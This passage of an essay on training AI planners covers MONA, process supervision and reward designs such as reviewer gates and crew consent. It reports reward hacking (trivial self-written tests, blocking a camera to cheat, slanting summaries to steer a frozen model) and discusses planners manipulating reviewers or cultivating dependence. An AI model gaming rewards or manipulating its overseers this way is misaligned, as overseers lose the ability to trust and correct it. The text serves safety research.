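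In a second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct but not for being thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the researchers' hidden tests.

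The third experiment used a small grid world in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects this, so a program that blocks the camera can score with both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's published data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. Training with MONA led to no cheating, and the program behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

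That overseer's judgement was perfect, because the researchers calculated it from a program that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe, since a program that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once.

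### When a frozen executor supplies the judgement

One way to estimate a step's future value is to have a frozen AI model finish the task and score the result. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, the problem returned. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would decide by the applicant's nationality without being told it.

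This is a problem for grading planners with frozen AI executors. Caddie and TraceLift, described earlier, use much the same kind of reward. Freezing an executor stops it from learning to cooperate with the planner, but the planner can still learn which tone influences it. The same weakness affects any path-specific reward that relies on a frozen executor to hold behaviour fixed, because freezing fixes the executor's parameters but not necessarily its behaviour.

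Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rank ways of judging a step by how much each depends on what actually happens. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer personally had to finish the job. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step is given that the AI system will do the rest of the job. Delegating the prediction to a stronger forecaster is riskier. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. Using simulated outcomes is riskier still, and using real outcomes is the same as ordinary training.

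A profit forecaster for shop plans would have the same problem as the traders. If invented deadlines raise profit, an accurate forecaster will give plan M a forecast of 14. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether a plan is good, including how it treats the crew, as well as whether it will make money.

MONA also has an intermediate form, in which a step gets credit for results over a short period and the overseer judges everything after that. In the grid world, longer periods generally led to better performance but also more cheating. A moderate period could still produce a program that did the task without cheating when the overseer's judgements were noisy. A planner might get credit for first-month sales plus a reviewer's view of the shop's position at the end of the month. That would reduce the planner's dependence on the reviewer but also reward any pressure that worked within the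 month.

### The case for supervising process

MONA is part of an older debate about whether to supervise an AI system's results or its reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argue for supervising the reasoning, or process. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had launched many similar telescopes and kept the design that did best. They propose breaking long tasks into short ones that people understand, then training the AI system on demonstrations and feedback for each.

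They give two main reasons for process supervision. It works where results are late, expensive or impossible to collect, as with long-range policy. It also gives an AI system no measured result to game. They argue that if corrupting a measurement is easier than doing well, a sufficiently capable system trained on that measurement will eventually corrupt it.

Both reasons apply well to planning. A reviewer can grade a relaunch plan the day the service writes it, without waiting three years for the shop's profit, which depends partly on luck. At best, an afternoon of reading could replace the 139 runs of each plan that a grader needed to distinguish A from B. But the reviewer's grades have to be accurate, and in Si and colleagues' study the early scores of individual research ideas hardly predicted the later ones.

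Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that process supervision won't last. A developer with a business measure can nearly always improve it by training the whole system on it, but the parts then no longer have meanings that anyone can check. They hope that a process-based system would reject such changes to itself. A commenter on their Alignment Forum post doubted that its maintainers would keep such a rule under commercial pressure, and thought that reusable, specialized components had a better chance because they are cheaper. A chain that pays for its planner out of profits would face that pressure.

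### Byrnes's doubts

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023) examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Byrnes now identifies this version with MONA and grants that it solves one real problem. If training never passes through real-world actions and their consequences, it won't reinforce an AI system for gaining power in the world.

Byrnes mainly doubts that the scheme would be useful. The AI system optimizes only for how its next step would look to an auditor, not for the project's success. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper the steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't know that. To steer training, the auditor has to be able to pick the proposal out from perhaps a million similar ones that would achieve nothing,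 so confirming that it is reasonable isn't enough. Byrnes thinks the problem will be worst for steps meant to gather information, such as a shop spending a week asking passers-by why they never come in, because the value of these steps is so hard to explain.

No auditor can recognise every good move. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA would make a move like that difficult or impossible to learn. They prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer's judgements are perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the overseer correctly values each step assuming the expert takes over afterwards. But they expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of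 the time.

How much this matters depends on the field. A shop relaunch probably offers few brilliant moves that every experienced retailer would fail to appreciate, so the loss there may be modest. It would be larger in scientific research, where a plan's value often lies in something the reviewers don't yet know.

Byrnes also doubts that the scheme would make a very capable system safe. To predict what an auditor will approve, the system has to form expectations about the future, and training might also give it preferences about that future. No choice of reward settles this, because the doubt is about which preferences the system learns.

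### Plans that work on their reader

MONA removes a planner's incentive to control later events, but a planner that depends on an overseer's opinion could still gain by steering the overseer's beliefs. Byrnes expects the explanations attached to each step to grow more elaborate, then manipulative, and then false where the overseer can't check them. On this view, MONA only replaces managing the executors with manipulating the overseer.

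Moving the incentive to manipulate from executors to reviewers still helps. A reviewer can take a week, consult a colleague and check the supplier's discount date, while a crew member told that the order must go out today has a few hours and a manager waiting. If the planner deceives the reviewer about a plan's steps, the result is usually a mediocre plan. Byrnes considers even successful manipulation of auditors much less dangerous than an AI system manipulating people into helping it escape. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect than cheating spread over several, and they advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For example, a developer might have people review a plan's budget, schedule and messages to staff separately.

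Controlling what each reviewer reads also helps. One reviewer can grade the steps after an editor has put them into a standard form and removed the planner's arguments for them. Another can read only the passages addressed to the crew and check whether they are true. The planner then gains little from charming the first reviewer or pressuring the crew. However, the first reviewer may miss a good reason for an unusual step.

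A reviewer who works with the same planner for years is more exposed. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that earns approval in each round and can also spend effort on making a person rely on it. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice changes like this:

**next share = (1 − decay) × current share + cultivation × (1 − current share)**

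If the current share is 20% and the decay is 5%, a plain message lowers the share to 19%, while a flattering message with a cultivation of 0.1 raises it to 27%. Making people dependent requires the adviser to give something up now for a later benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes it in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions.

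The exact number is specific to the example, but resetting the adviser's relationship with the person often enough removes the incentive. Oberman shows that resetting doesn't recover what the person has already lost. A developer can apply this by rotating reviewers and keeping the planner from remembering them. Rewarding each plan only for its own review, as MONA does, should have a similar effect, because a plan gets no extra reward for making the reviewer more lenient toward the next one.

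### Using results without training on them

One way to combine results and reviews is to train the planner only on reviewers' judgements and use profits to find out which reviewers to trust. If a reviewer's preferred plans are worth 6 more than the plans they reject, 139 randomly assigned runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. That is a lot of runs for comparing a single pair of plans, but the reviewer can then grade thousands more.

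Correcting reviewers by profit can teach them to like plan M. A reviewer who learns that plans with urgent deadlines earn more than expected will start to approve of urgent deadlines, and the planner will learn to supply them. The developer can avoid most of this by correcting reviewers only on questions about steps, such as how many people a new window brings in. Alternatively, an editor can remove the pressure from plans before the audit. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a related compromise for their business adviser, which uses predicted results only to break ties between decisions that look about equally good in advance.

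A second mixed design pays only for plans that both satisfy a reviewer and improve results. TraceLift includes a term of this kind, the product of quality and uplift. Suppose that shops without a plan average zero, so that uplift equals average profit, and a reviewer gives A and F a quality of 0.9 and M a quality of 0.3:

| Plan | Uplift | Quality | Quality × uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
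| F | 13 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| M | 14 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

This produces the ranking a developer would want and doesn't require a model of the crew. But enough uplift can still outweigh poor quality. A plan with a quality of 0.3 would beat F if its pressure raised the uplift above 39.

The developer can close that gap by using the review as a gate, so that a plan scores its uplift if it passes and zero if it fails. Whether this works depends on how often the reviewer catches pressure. Adding M's deadlines to plan F would raise its uplift from 13 to 23 if the gains add up. The deadlines would therefore raise the plan's expected score unless the reviewer catches them more than about 43% of the time. If a caught plan scores −20 instead of zero, that threshold falls to about 23%. But with harsh penalties, a reviewer who wrongly fails honest plans would push the planner towards bland ones.

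### Consent as a constraint

The people who carry out a plan can also be allowed to refuse the parts meant to influence them. Before work begins, someone other than the planner tells them which parts those are and why they are there. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a checklist that similarly asks organisations to tell users when a system is meant to influence their decisions or behaviour. The checklist also calls for criteria that separate legitimate influence from manipulation in each setting.

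Disclosure's advantage over the other designs is that it changes the result itself. It applies the earlier test of whether a passage still works on people who know why it is there. Plan M's average should fall from 14 towards 4, while plan F's should stay at 13. The developer can then reward ordinary profit without modelling the crew or estimating how it would have behaved under another plan.

Consent should decide which plans are eligible but shouldn't itself earn a reward, or the planner will learn to write plans that are good at obtaining consent. The owner can't consent for the crew. Employees also may not feel free to refuse a plan that head office has approved, so a plan that openly pressures them could still pass. The consent requirement would be stronger if someone outside the company collected refusals privately.

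The designs compare as follows:

| Reward | Good steps | Executor fitting | Executor management | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, with plans assigned at random | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit | In every grade, but averages out over independent runs |
| Path-specific, all crew behaviour held fixed | Full credit if the model is right | None | None, apart from errors in the model | A simulation can give every plan the same luck |
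| Path-specific, understanding left free | Full credit if the model is right | Credit for what works through understanding | None, apart from errors in the model or in measuring understanding | A simulation can give every plan the same luck |
| Reviewer's advance judgement (MONA for a single plan) | Credit for what the reviewer can foresee | Credit for what the reviewer recognizes | Credit if the reviewer misses or likes it; manipulating the reviewer also pays | None, but reviewers make errors of their own |
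| Results of a frozen AI executor | Credit for steps the AI can carry out | Credit for fitting that AI | Credit for steering that AI | Small after many runs |
| Advance judgement, with profit used to audit reviewers | Credit for what reviewers can foresee, which audits may improve | Credit for what reviewers recognize | As for advance judgement, plus whatever the audits teach reviewers to like | Only in the audits |
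| Review as a gate, then uplift | Full credit if the plan passes | Full credit if the plan passes | Credit for what the reviewer misses | In every grade, as with profit |
| Profit, with disclosure and consent | Full credit | Full credit | Credit for what still works on people who know about it and agree | In every grade, as with profit |
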